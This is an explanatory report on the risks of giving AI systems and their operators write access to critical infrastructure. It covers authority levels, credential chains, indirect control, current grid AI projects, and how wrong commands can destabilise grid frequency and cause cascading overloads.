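# Risks of giving AI systems and the companies that run them control over critical infrastructure

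## What does it mean to give an AI system write access?

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and software that a society cannot do without for long, such as the systems that supply electricity, carry communications and process payments. Computers already operate much of it. In the control room of an electricity grid, a few people watch thousands of measurements and send commands to substations many kilometres away. At a satellite ground station, which sends commands to satellites and receives their data, software points the dish at each satellite as it passes. In a clearing and settlement network, computers work out what each bank owes the others and then make the transfers, which are legally final.

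An AI system has *write access* to critical infrastructure when it can change the infrastructure's state, for example by opening a circuit breaker, dropping a satellite's contact with an antenna, or releasing or blocking a payment. *Read access* only lets it receive data. The terms come from computing, where a user may have permission to read a file but not to change it.

Power grids, satellite ground stations and clearing networks all run on a continuous stream of commands, and many other services depend on them. A grid must match supply to consumption at every moment, a satellite in low orbit stays in view of an antenna for only minutes, and payments fall due all day, so nobody can halt the commands for a week to investigate a fault. Hospitals depend on electricity, weather forecasts on satellite data, and wages on clearing. The three don't fit neatly into the category of operational technology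 (OT), which the US standards institute NIST defines in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Breakers and antenna motors fit that definition, but a ledger entry at a clearing house hardly does, because its effect is legal.

### Four degrees of authority

Suppose a transmission line can safely carry 400 megawatts (MW) but is carrying 430 because of strong wind. The grid operator, the company that balances and switches the network, can relieve the line by lowering the output of a wind farm on one side of the line and raising the output of a gas plant on the other. If each megawatt moved from the wind farm to the gas plant takes 0.6 MW off the line, the operator has to move 30 / 0.6 = 50 MW to clear the 30 MW overload. An AI system could take part in this task with any of four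 degrees of authority.

- **Reading.** The AI system receives the measurements and shows the dispatcher, the person on duty in the control room, that the line is at 107.5% of its limit. The dispatcher works out the remedy.
- **Recommending.** The AI system calculates the 50 MW and names the two plants. The dispatcher types the new setpoints (the target values that a controller is told to hold) into the control-room software. A bad recommendation does harm only if a person follows it.
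- **Acting after human approval.** The AI system prepares both commands and they wait in a queue. The dispatcher presses a button and the software transmits them.
- **Acting alone.** The AI system detects the overload, sends both commands and reports afterwards. The dispatcher can still reverse them, but by then the plants have begun to move.

An AI system gains write access when it goes from recommending actions to carrying them out after a person approves, because it then has a working connection to the equipment. People tend to confuse this step with the next one, where the system no longer needs approval. How well an approval requirement protects the equipment depends on which program enforces it. If the control-room software refuses any command that lacks a dispatcher's confirmation, the AI system cannot bypass the dispatcher. But if the AI system's own code displays the approval button,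 its connection to the equipment works even when nobody clicks.

In 2024 the US Department of Energy used a coarser distinction, between AI-assisted and AI-directed control. Read plainly, control is AI-assisted when a person makes the decision with the software's help, and AI-directed when the software's output itself becomes the command. The distinction is useful for sorting products quickly, but it is hard to apply to commands that need approval. A dispatcher who studies one proposal an hour is clearly being assisted. The term is doubtful for one who confirms several a minute, although the technical arrangement is identical.

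### The six levels of grid automation

In 2020, VDE ETG, the power engineering society of the German association VDE, published a finer scale in *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*. The scale adapts the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving.

| Level | Who starts the function and who releases the command |
|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The dispatcher reads the measurements, chooses setpoints and sends them by remote control |
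| 1, assistance | Software calculates in the background and supplies information (1a) or proposes actions (1b); the dispatcher decides |
| 2, partial automation | The dispatcher switches a function on; it then regulates without further release |
| 3, conditional automation | A condition that the dispatcher defined beforehand starts the function; it regulates without further release |
| 4, high automation | Conditional automation covers normal operation and common faults; the dispatcher steps in for rare disturbances |
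| 5, full automation | People set targets, conditions and rules and start the system; it needs no dispatcher |

In 2020 VDE ETG found nothing in German control rooms above level 3. Congestion relief, the task in the example, was at level 1b, where the control system proposed which plants to adjust and a person typically gave final approval. In its ten-year roadmap, the society planned to move that task to level 3, with the software approving its own setpoints some of the time. *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung*, a 2024 conference talk, presented first results from a team revising both the levels and the roadmap.

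The scale measures how much a person still does, which is closely related to write access but not the same. Level 1b covers both recommending and acting after approval, so two control rooms at that level may differ in whether the software can send commands at all. "Acting alone" spans levels 2 to 5.

The levels also don't distinguish between kinds of software. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers in stages when the grid's frequency falls too low, is already at level 3 and can drop up to half of the grid's load. People reasonably accept this because an engineer chose the frequency thresholds and can list every condition that will trigger it. A machine-learning model derives its behaviour from data, and no engineer can write such a list for a large model. Two functions at level 3 can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

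### Who holds the credentials

In this report, the *AI system* is software made up of a model and the program that turns the model's output into requests to other software. The *AI operator* is the company, or its staff, that runs the AI system and holds the credentials the system uses to act. The *infrastructure owner* is the body legally responsible for the grid, ground network or clearing system.

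One company can be both AI operator and infrastructure owner. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik* (Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues, 2025), a study for VDE ETG, describes AI applications for grid control that run either on the control centre's own computers or in a public cloud. A grid operator that hosts the model itself fills both roles, with no outside company between the model and the grid. When the model runs in another firm's data centre, that firm's employees administer the software that issues the requests, and the grid operator sees only the requests that arrive. Equipment suppliers and the contractors who install and maintain systems may also have accounts. In joint guidance with agencies from other countries, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, therefore want owners to settle in advance which of these parties is responsible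 for what.

If a grid operator lets an outside company's AI system respond to overloads on its own, the system might order a wind farm to cut its output from 200 MW to 150 MW. That command would pass from the control system over a telecontrol link to a station, and then to an individual bay. Stiasny and colleagues describe this chain, though the details vary from one installation to another.

1. The model outputs a request to set the wind farm to 150 MW. The program around it attaches a credential, for instance the secret key of a service account, and sends the request to the control-room software. The AI operator holds this key. The grid operator issued it and can cancel it.
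2. The control-room software checks whether the account may change this setpoint and, if the grid operator has built in such a test, whether 150 MW is a plausible value. It then passes the command to SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system through which a control room reads remote equipment and sends it commands. From here on the command travels under the SCADA system's own identity, and the grid operator holds that credential.
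3. SCADA transmits the command over the telecontrol link to a remote terminal unit, a small computer at the wind farm's substation. The unit accepts commands from the SCADA server that it recognises. Older telecontrol protocols often do not authenticate the sender at all, and then a place on the network is the only credential.
4. The terminal unit hands the setpoint to the wind farm's controller, which adjusts the turbines until their measured output matches. The wind farm's owner or its maintenance contractor holds the passwords to the controller, but a valid setpoint from the grid operator does not need them.

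With a single account at the top of the control chain, the AI operator can move every device that the account covers. Nothing at the terminal unit shows whether a dispatcher or a model issued a command, so if the control-room software does not record this, investigators will not be able to find it in records further down the chain. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise owners to log the AI system under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines.

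If the wind farm feeds into another company's regional network, that company should check the command before carrying it out. In German practice, as VDE ETG described it in 2020, one grid operator's control system does not directly switch equipment in another's network, and the company that carries out a command always checks it first. Write access is also limited to equipment that can be controlled remotely. In 2020, local networks at medium and low voltage had little or no remote control, and staff drove out to do most of the switching by hand. The roadmap extends remote control into those networks, so the same write access will reach more equipment in later years.

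Protection devices in the switchgear disconnect equipment when local measurements leave safe limits, and they usually work independently of the control system. If a wrong command overloads the line badly enough, they should disconnect it regardless of any SCADA command. VDE ETG noted a recent exception, "special protection schemes", which use data from the control system to determine whether to disconnect equipment. Where a grid relies on such a scheme, a fault in the control room can also affect the protection.

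### Where AI tools sit

Engineers commonly sort industrial systems into layers with the Purdue model. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators that touch the physical process. Level 1 holds local controllers, including remote terminal units. Level 2 holds SCADA and the operators' screens, and level 3 holds site-wide systems such as historians (databases of past measurements). Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, which include planning software and email. The wind-farm command entered the grid operator's systems from outside and passed down to level 0.

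According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the operational network. In most of the agencies' examples, the model only reads data or makes recommendations, as when it detects early signs of a failing machine and alerts someone. The clearest exceptions are at level 1, where some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads or holding equipment in a known safe state.

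An AI tool's authority depends on how the layers are connected, not on which layer it is in. Language models sit furthest from the equipment, but one on the business network with an account on the SCADA system could affect every substation in the region, while a small model inside one controller can affect only what that controller governs.

### The label "agent"

Vendors and journalists often treat the word "agent" as a sign of how much authority a system has, but it is an unreliable one. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a September 2026 article from the German specialist publisher Haufe, notes that the German Energy Agency has used the word for cooperating software components that follow fixed rules. Germany's federal office for information security instead uses it for software built on a language model that can act without a person confirming each step.

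The label "AI agent" can mislead, because a system described that way may have no write access. *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026), from the applied research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, presents GridCompanion, a system for grid control rooms that the institute calls an AI agent. A language model selects and runs conventional analysis tools, and it runs on the grid operator's premises without needing an internet connection. Munich's municipal utility has been trying the system out on load-flow calculations. GridCompanion's connection to the grid operator's systems is read-only, so it cannot operate a switch, though it can give a dispatcher a wrong answer.

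The other case is a network-planning pilot at a regional grid company. Haufe reports that one software component reads incoming documents and requests any that are missing, and another copies information from the documents into the planning data. Staff check the results. Unlike the control-room "agent", this system has write access, although network planning sounds far less sensitive. Haufe suggests judging each step by what it can change, how often it runs, whether someone can undo it before damage occurs, and whether anyone can verify the result. A wrong entry in a planning file usually passes that test, since a colleague can correct it next week. But if the entry gave the position of a buried cable, someone would have to correct it before digging started.

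### Indirect write access

An AI system can move equipment without a control-room account if it can edit something that another system acts on. The overloaded line's 400 MW limit, for example, is a number in a database, and many grid operators now adjust such limits to the weather because wind and cold air cool the conductors. An AI tool that only calculates and stores this limit can still move equipment if a conventional function at level 3 uses the limit to relieve overloads automatically.

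If the AI tool stores 360 MW by mistake, the function calculates an overload of 70 MW instead of 30 MW and shifts about 117 MW of generation when 50 MW would have been enough. If the tool stores 440 MW, the function detects no overload and leaves 430 MW on a line that can carry only 400 MW. In both cases, the AI tool has issued no command, and an investigator reading the SCADA log would find an approved function working as designed.

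Write access to a schedule can also give control over equipment. An antenna follows a timetable of satellite passes, so anyone who can edit the timetable can control where the antenna points. In a clearing network, changing a credit limit can hold up payments even if nobody decided to block them. Changing the program inside a controller can also change what the equipment does. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for extra points of human intervention where AI actively updates control logic.

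Protection settings are perhaps the most serious example. Stiasny and colleagues examine several uses of AI, including software that calculates and optimises the settings of protection devices. These devices act independently of SCADA during a fault, but they rely on thresholds that somebody loaded earlier. The AI system is only making a recommendation if an engineer reviews the proposed thresholds and loads them, but if the software loads them itself, it has write access to the devices that are supposed to limit the damage from mistakes made elsewhere.

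Even a forecasting model can gain write access without any change to the model itself. A prediction of tomorrow's solar output is only information as long as a planner reads it and decides what to do. If the same prediction goes straight into a program that schedules power plants, it sets their output without a person deciding.

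## Why would infrastructure owners grant it, and how far have they gone?

Grid operators have practical reasons to let software act without waiting for a person, including the number of things they must coordinate. In July 2026, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said the American grid has roughly 200 million access points, 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). Operators prepare for the coming hours and days by simulating what might happen. Hamann said they analyse only a few of the plausible scenarios, which can run into the billions.

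Many of the newer devices are small and belong to customers. A *virtual power plant* is software that coordinates thousands or millions of solar panels, car chargers, thermostats and batteries so that together they work like a power station. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a US Department of Energy projection that virtual power plants could meet 10 to 20% of peak demand by 2030. If a fleet of 100,000 cars adjusts its charging every five minutes, the software makes 28.8 million decisions a day, so a person can approve the overall plan but not every command.

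Disturbances have become faster as well. Data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds, according to an announcement from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, published by AZoM. Todd Hay, a researcher there, said that people can't work at that speed, so grids need automated tools. But the tools he described sort information so that a person can make an informed decision, and nobody can read a recommendation in 50 milliseconds. A large language model can't write one in that time either, so simple controllers and protection devices will still have to handle such events.

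The argument from speed is stronger for events that take seconds or minutes, such as a storm that knocks out several lines in a row. A dispatcher facing forty alarms may approve the right command only after the next line has tripped, in which case waiting for approval makes the outage worse.

Grid companies are also short of experienced people. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST gives this as a reason for building GridCompanion, its control-room assistant. In planning offices, the bottleneck is the connection study, a calculation of how a new power plant or data centre would affect the grid. T&D World reports that more than 2,000 gigawatts (GW) of generation and storage were waiting to connect to the US transmission grid at the end of 2025. Projects that started operating that year had spent a median of more than five years in the connection process.

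Another reason is money. When a power line is full, operators have to run expensive plants while cheaper ones elsewhere stand idle. CSIS estimates that this costs the United States over $20 billion a year. Software that adjusts line limits to the weather can let the same wires carry more power than the traditional fixed limits allow.

AI systems need only read access to the grid to improve forecasts, simulate more scenarios and speed up studies, since a person can act on the results. Write access is useful when there are too many commands for people to approve, or too little time to approve them.

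### RAND's model of a cold week

Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues at the research institute RAND tried to estimate the benefits in *The use of AI for improving energy security* (2024). They tested three applications using PyPSA, a computer model of the power system. RAND describes the test as covering one very cold week in Europe, when the grid strained to heat homes.

*Load reduction* did best. It uses software to continuously adjust the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings so that they hold their temperature with less energy. It more than doubled the system's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. *Load shifting*, which moves consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by waiting until evening to start a washing machine, had little effect on prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind-farm turbines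 saved almost nothing.

The two applications that helped both operate on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Van Soest and colleagues found no evidence that AI on the grid's side was effective, though they warn that their method may explain this. They also found that combining applications would not necessarily improve energy security in every respect. The study therefore supports automating radiators and washing machines but gives owners hardly any reason to let AI control circuit breakers.

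The 10% figure needs some caution too, because it comes from a cold week, when reserves are scarce and each megawatt saved is worth more. It also applies to software that works as intended. In a separate RAND simulation, which is relevant to how harmful commands arise, grid performance declined once many operators had AI.

### Control rooms and planning offices

CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their assets, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises them. The best-documented projects also use AI in an advisory role.

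| System | What it may do | Stage | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridCompanion (Fraunhofer IOSB-AST) | Read data, run analyses | Three pilot customers | The developer and one customer |
| AI Genie (California ISO) | Recommend | In nightly use | The grid operator for its advisory role, the vendor for its results |
| Planning agents (Duke Energy, AWS) | Prepare and run studies | In use | AWS for the time saved, Duke Energy for who decides |
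| Control-room tools (PNNL, AWS) | Recommend | Tests in a laboratory control room | The laboratory |
| Topology control (Siemens Energy) | Recommend | Prototype planned | The developer |

GridCompanion has the least authority of the five. Besides the load-flow calculations in Munich, its uses include clarifying faults, checking grid data, writing documentation and training new staff. According to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026), grid companies have begun trying it in operational environments. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST sells a four-phase introduction that ends with helping the customer move the tool into regular control-centre work.

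California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, uses AI to check requests to take lines and power plants out of service for maintenance. A wrong entry in such a request can distort the studies and market calculations that rely on it. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, two of its staff, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described a prototype that would flag anomalies, identify the affected parts of the grid and recommend next steps based on procedures and past cases. They wrote that the AI would only advise and that operators would "retain final decision authority".

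The tool has since gone into production, according to its vendor, OATI. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by OATI executive Khuhro, reports results that California ISO presented at a 2026 conference. The grid operator also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role it receives more than 700 new requests a day, which take its analysts about 40 hours to review. Each night the tool analyses over 500 requests for the next day in less than eight minutes. Its components include what Khuhro calls "autonomous agents", which start analyses on their own when something happens, but human reviewers still make the decisions.

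Those figures measure speed, and Khuhro doesn't report how often the tool misses a dangerous request. When the conference audience asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing the AI with classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That defence is weaker if busy reviewers look closely only at the requests the tool has flagged.

Duke Energy, a large American utility, uses agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, for connection studies. The agents prepare data and run the utility's existing simulation software. The reported cut from about two weeks to hours covers only data preparation, and T&D World attributes the figure to AWS alone. A Duke Energy manager said that engineers lead the work and make all final decisions. The agents take actions, but only within a study, so an engineer has time to find a mistake before anyone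 builds a line because of it.

Other planning tools divide the work in the same way. In *Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI*, Gao, Santos Xavier and Qiu (2026) of Argonne National Laboratory have a language model write code that calls conventional solvers, the programs that do the mathematics. They consider language models unreliable as solvers and expect the power sector to reject black-box answers for tasks such as clearing electricity markets. Their system logs every step for a person to review. So far they have only demonstrated it, and they acknowledge that they still need a fair test of the agent against an expert.

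Pacific Northwest National Laboratory works closer to real-time operation, though not on a live grid. In May 2026 it announced a programme that would begin in a simulated control room (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026), and it later brought in Amazon Web Services to test tools for events such as wildfires, hurricanes and attacks. Khuhro describes the laboratory's design for an agent that follows a dispatcher's usual steps. The agent checks for overloads and voltage problems, looks for ways to reroute power, and then tests its proposed fix by simulating further equipment failures. The laboratory's Alex Anderson told the same conference that language models invent data categories and sometimes ignore instructions, and that an agent working from stale data could contribute to cascading failures. In a slide on its own control-room "co-operator", Amazon Web Services (2026) likewise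 leaves assessment and decisions to a person.

The Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science, will add more such projects. The Department of Energy announced 278 Genesis projects in July 2026, several of them about running grids. The one closest to the control room is led by Siemens Energy and its partners, including the municipal utility in Orlando. They are working on *topology control*, which relieves crowded lines by switching others in or out. The project's title includes the word "autonomous", but Siemens Energy says operators will review every recommendation before anyone acts on it. POWER notes that nearly all the awards are for a first phase, which only has to show that an approach merits more funding. Hamann's claim that AI can finish connection studies "literally in minutes" also comes from a developer. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab, Amazon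 Web Services Partner to Connect AI Data Centers* explains that his laboratory is building such a tool.

### Systems that already act without approval

Software has operated parts of the grid for decades without anyone approving each command. Automatic generation control adjusts power plants every few seconds according to a fixed formula. ServerNews' *«Защитники энергосети»* describes how Britain's Economy 7 programme rewarded households in the 1970s for running electric heaters at night. A timer with a fixed schedule is enough for that.

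Machine learning has entered this kind of automation mainly on the customer's side of the meter. The load-reduction and load-shifting software that RAND modelled acts on its own and has started to come into use in recent years. One broadcast signal can switch off a million water heaters, so for simple jobs CSIS seems to go too far in arguing that only recent advances in AI make it possible to coordinate thousands or millions of devices in real time. Learning helps with harder jobs, such as predicting when each driver will leave or how quickly each house will cool. Even then, the model may only supply a forecast that a fixed rule turns into a charging command. In that case its write access is indirect, and its owner can limit the damage by limiting what the rule can command.

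RAND's remark that grid operators already use AI to isolate faults is harder to assess. Isolating a fault means opening switches, which certainly requires write access. But RAND names no operator, and conventional automation has long done the same job.

Data centres are a newer case, and each site is much larger. In November 2026 OpenAI promised to use less power at the US campuses it develops itself when emergencies strain the grid (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). The first site is a 3.2 GW campus under construction in Georgia. ServerNews reports that OpenAI agreed with the local utility, Georgia Power, to free up to 1 GW there, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Utilities used to arrange such cuts by contacting factories and coordinating by hand, but automated data centres can respond in less than a minute, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI ще намалява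 потреблението на центровете си за данни*. OpenAI will negotiate the size, speed and duration of the cuts with each utility.

Under this arrangement OpenAI controls its own demand and has no access to Georgia Power's switches. Its software can still affect the grid by removing or restoring a gigawatt of demand. This doesn't require machine learning, since the software can follow a fixed rule when the utility sends a signal. There is some evidence that the hardware can adjust this way. In December 2025 the British company National Grid ran a controlled trial with Nvidia and others, which ServerNews says confirmed that AI data centres can change their consumption on demand. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has also run pilots, according to E&E News' *How Big Tech and Big Power are locking arms*. The Georgia campus has no record of adjusting its demand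 yet.

There is little public evidence of how much control infrastructure owners in China have given AI. Van Soest and colleagues list China among the places where electricity systems already use AI, but that doesn't show that a model sets the output of Chinese power plants without approval.

### OpenAI's meetings with utilities

OpenAI met American utilities several times in 2026 to discuss security, and it confirmed the meetings to Politico. The talks began on 20 July, according to Politico's *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026). That month, OpenAI hosted the security chiefs of a dozen large utilities in San Francisco. It held another gathering in early September, with Dominion Energy and Southern California Edison among the guests. Days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to executives at an industry meeting in Colorado, which Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern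 Co. and NextEra Energy attended. The timing was awkward because OpenAI was still disclosing its products' part in a large cyberattack.

Altman discussed how OpenAI tries to keep people from using its models to attack the grid, and offered the utilities help through Daybreak, the company's cybersecurity programme. OpenAI had just committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. Its president, Greg Brockman, announced the plan to 300 security leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The subsidy matters because regulators restrict which technology costs utilities can pass on to customers.

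Neither Mak's report nor OpenAI's announcement describes any write access to grid controls. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI offers to help defenders review old code, analyse suspicious activity, find weaknesses, and develop and test fixes. The announcement says the utilities at the September gathering serve more than half of the US population. That figure doesn't measure the programme's reach, because it counts only the utilities that came to a meeting, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out.

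A security tool could still gain write access later if a utility lets it install fixes in control-room software or a substation controller instead of leaving that to engineers. OpenAI says its own software-repair system prepares tested fixes for review, which is the more cautious arrangement. Each utility will have to decide whether to keep that review.

### Language-model agents with direct control

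Researchers have let AI agents operate simulated grids. At Fraunhofer, Schäfer and Kummerow built an agent for local distribution grids that relieves overloaded lines by reconfiguring the network or adjusting transformer taps, the settings that change a transformer's voltage. In their first experiments, it did so consistently across several scenarios. Such a test can show that an agent picks sensible actions when the simulation is accurate, but it gives little evidence of how the agent would perform at a real substation where a sensor has failed or the network map is out of date.

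According to public reports, language-model agents on live grids read data, give advice and run studies. None of the utilities and grid operators named above says it lets an agent open a breaker or change a setpoint by itself. This is decent evidence about the projects that companies choose to publicise, but weaker evidence about the rest. Utilities have security reasons not to publish which login accounts can operate their equipment, and vendors selling to cautious customers have good reason to emphasise that a person decides.

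Accounts of several of these projects use the phrase "human in the loop", which can describe either an agent with no connection to the equipment or one whose finished commands wait for a person to click to approve them. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to see the permissions for the agent's account and know which program enforces the approval. Auditors can ask for both, and New York has begun auditing its utilities' use of AI, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The fleets of cars, batteries and thermostats already act without human approval, but the public doesn't know how many of their commands depend on a learned model and how many on a rule that an engineer wrote.

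## What can wrong commands do to an electricity grid?

The effect of a charging command on the grid depends on how much power it moves, where, and how quickly, not on whether a learned model or an engineer's rule produced it. Judging the danger therefore first requires understanding how a grid normally keeps running.

### Balance, frequency and reserves

Power lines store no electricity, so plants must generate it at the moment customers use it. Batteries help, but they too must charge and discharge at the right times. In an alternating-current grid, the current reverses direction in a cycle that repeats 50 times per second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America, and the large generators all turn in step with it. When customers draw more power than the plants produce, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. When plants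 produce too much, the frequency rises.

A grid's frequency varies slightly all day. Large deviations can make turbines vibrate until their blades are damaged, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). If the frequency falls very low, automatic load shedding cuts off power to some customers.

The rotating machines are heavy, so they don't slow down immediately. This *inertia* can't restore the balance, but it gives other equipment time to act. Wind and solar plants mostly connect through inverters, electronic converters with no heavy mass turning in step with the grid, so inertia declines as they replace older plants. In *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021), ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, expects that decline to continue steadily from 2025 to 2040.

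The grid operator restores the balance with *reserves*, which are generating capacity, batteries or flexible demand that it can call on. Many imbalances disappear after some minutes, but the loss of a power plant lasts longer, and reserves have to cover it the whole time (ENTSO-E, 2012). Continental Europe uses reserves in stages, listed in ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019). Containment reserve reacts automatically to the frequency and stops it falling. Automatic restoration reserve then brings it back towards 50 Hz, and manual restoration reserve follows within 15 minutes. Slower replacement reserve frees the others for the next failure.

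### How fast frequency falls

A short formula gives the speed of the fall in the first moment after a sudden loss:

rate of frequency change = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

- f0 is the normal frequency in hertz.
- ΔP is the sudden gap between supply and demand, in gigawatts (GW).
- H is the inertia constant in seconds: how long the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply their full rated output.
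- S is the combined rating of those machines in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), a unit that can be read here as gigawatts.

The formula follows from the conservation of energy. The rotating machines store H × S, so with H = 4 s and S = 300 GVA they hold 1,200 gigajoules. A sudden loss of 3 GW of generation draws 3 gigajoules from them every second, or 0.25% of the total. The energy of a rotating mass grows with the square of its speed, so losing 0.25% of the energy slows the machines by about half as much, 0.125%. On a 50 Hz grid, the frequency therefore initially falls by 0.0625 Hz per second.

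The table compares this hypothetical grid with one a tenth of its size. Both lose 3 GW and have the same inertia constant.

| | Large grid | Small grid |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of rotating machines (S) | 300 GVA | 30 GVA |
| Stored energy (H × S) | 1,200 gigajoules | 120 gigajoules |
| Initial rate of fall | 0.0625 Hz per second | 0.625 Hz per second |
| Time to fall 1 Hz if nothing responded | 16 s | 1.6 s |

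A fall of 1 Hz from the normal 50 Hz is serious because continental Europe starts disconnecting customers (load shedding) at about 49 Hz. In practice, reserves respond and slow the fall. Frequency containment reserve must reach full output within 30 seconds, and it starts to act well before then, which is fast enough for the large grid. In the small grid it would come too late, and load shedding would have to correct most of the imbalance.

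A dispatcher can do little in 1.6 seconds, or even in 16. Someone who sees an alarm must work out what has failed and choose a remedy before acting, and 1.6 seconds is barely enough to read the alarm. If an AI system acts alone and reports afterwards, the dispatcher's ability to reverse its commands is useful when it moves 50 MW between two plants, but of little use when a command removes several gigawatts at once. A person could still stop such a command if the system needed approval before sending it.

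The figure of 3 GW comes from European practice. Continental Europe's grid operators historically sized their frequency containment reserve (FCR) to withstand a sudden 3 GW imbalance in either direction, which they call the *reference incident*, according to the Italian energy regulator ARERA (2025). That amount of reserve had proved sufficient, according to ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning*. In December 2025 the operators wrote a probabilistic method into their agreement instead. The reserve must now cover at least the reference incident, and the method aims to cover imbalances likely to occur once in 20 years.

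An imbalance above 3 GW does not automatically cause a blackout. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) simulated imbalances of up to 10% of total load, or as much as 44 GW. Emergency measures such as load shedding worked well up to about 5%, which in the largest case was roughly 22 GW, about seven times the 3 GW reference incident. This result holds only if the grid does not split into separate parts.

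A grid that splits is in much more danger. According to ENTSO-E's *Frequency stability criteria*, lower inertia is not critical when an interconnected Europe loses 3,000 MW, but it would have a significant effect in a split like that of November 2006. If a region with 60 GVA of its own machines is importing 6 GW when it is cut off from its neighbours, its frequency starts to fall at 0.625 Hz per second, the same rate as in the small grid. Plants that disconnect because the frequency is changing rapidly make the shortage worse, so European rules require them to stay connected up to a set rate of change of frequency (RoCoF), as ENTSO-E's *RoCoF withstand capability* explains.

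### Sudden loss of generation or load

An AI system could cause a 3 GW imbalance without access to a power plant. If each home charger draws 7 kilowatts, about 430,000 cars that start charging in the same second would add 3 GW of demand. The fleet of 100,000 cars mentioned earlier would add 0.7 GW. A company that manages chargers or heat pumps could cause such a jump by accident, for instance if every device received the same signal that a cheap-rate period had begun, or if they all reconnected together after a server fault. A manufacturer with remote access to enough solar inverters could cause a similar imbalance by changing how much power they supply.

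The danger comes from the devices acting at the same time. If the same cars started charging gradually over 20 minutes, demand would grow by 150 MW a minute, and power plants across a large grid could raise their output fast enough to match. Limiting the size of each command therefore helps, but it does little if the software can send a hundred commands in a second.

Data centres pose the same problem at fewer sites. The 1 GW that OpenAI has agreed to free up in Georgia is a third of Europe's 3 GW reference incident, and the campus's planned 3.2 GW slightly exceeds it. This comparison is only a guide to scale, because the American grid has its own reserve rules. Restoring the 1 GW of demand at the wrong moment could do as much harm as failing to cut it.

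Commands can also cut customers off directly. On 23 December 2015, outside attackers remotely operated the breakers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that the companies believed the attackers had acquired legitimate credentials beforehand. The three attacks took place within 30 minutes of each other, and the US government later attributed them to Russian state actors.

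CISA based its account on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations. The American investigators could not independently examine the technical evidence, but many separate interviews and some documents supported the account.

The breakers worked as designed. They opened on command because nothing at the equipment could show that the sender was unauthorized. The wind farm's terminal unit in the earlier example has the same weakness. An AI operator's credentials are legitimate, so it would be hard to tell from the commands alone whether they came from the operator or from an intruder who had stolen its credentials. A mistake by the model would be just as hard to spot.

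The outage was smaller than the other two blackouts described here. The attackers switched off local distribution networks, and the rest of the Ukrainian grid kept running. The companies restored power within a few hours, according to eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber-Attack*. They took much longer to recover their computers, because the attackers had erased software on some of them. The companies were still operating under constraints when the American team reported.

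### Overloads that spread

Electricity divides among all the available paths in a grid, and more of it flows where the resistance is lower, so operators can't send it down one chosen line. When a line switches off, its power moves to the remaining lines almost instantly.

Suppose three identical lines connect a group of power plants to a city, and each can safely carry 400 MW. They are carrying 300 MW each, so the control room has no alarms. If one line fails, the other two carry 450 MW each and begin to overheat. Hot conductors stretch and sag, and if one touches a tree, it causes a short circuit and protective equipment disconnects the line. The last line would then have to carry all 900 MW.

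To prevent this, grid operators follow the *N-1 rule*, under which the grid must survive the failure of any single important component. In the example, the three lines may carry at most 800 MW between them, so that two can carry the load if the third fails. After one line fails, the operator has to reduce the flow to at most 400 MW, because either remaining line might have to carry everything alone. North American rules in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to do this.

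A command can break the N-1 rule without overloading anything. If an AI system shifts another 100 MW of cheap generation onto the three lines when they are carrying 800 MW, each line stays far below its limit. The grid works normally until another component fails, perhaps weeks later. Approving two maintenance outages for the same afternoon can have the same result, so it matters how many dangerous requests California ISO's screening tool misses.

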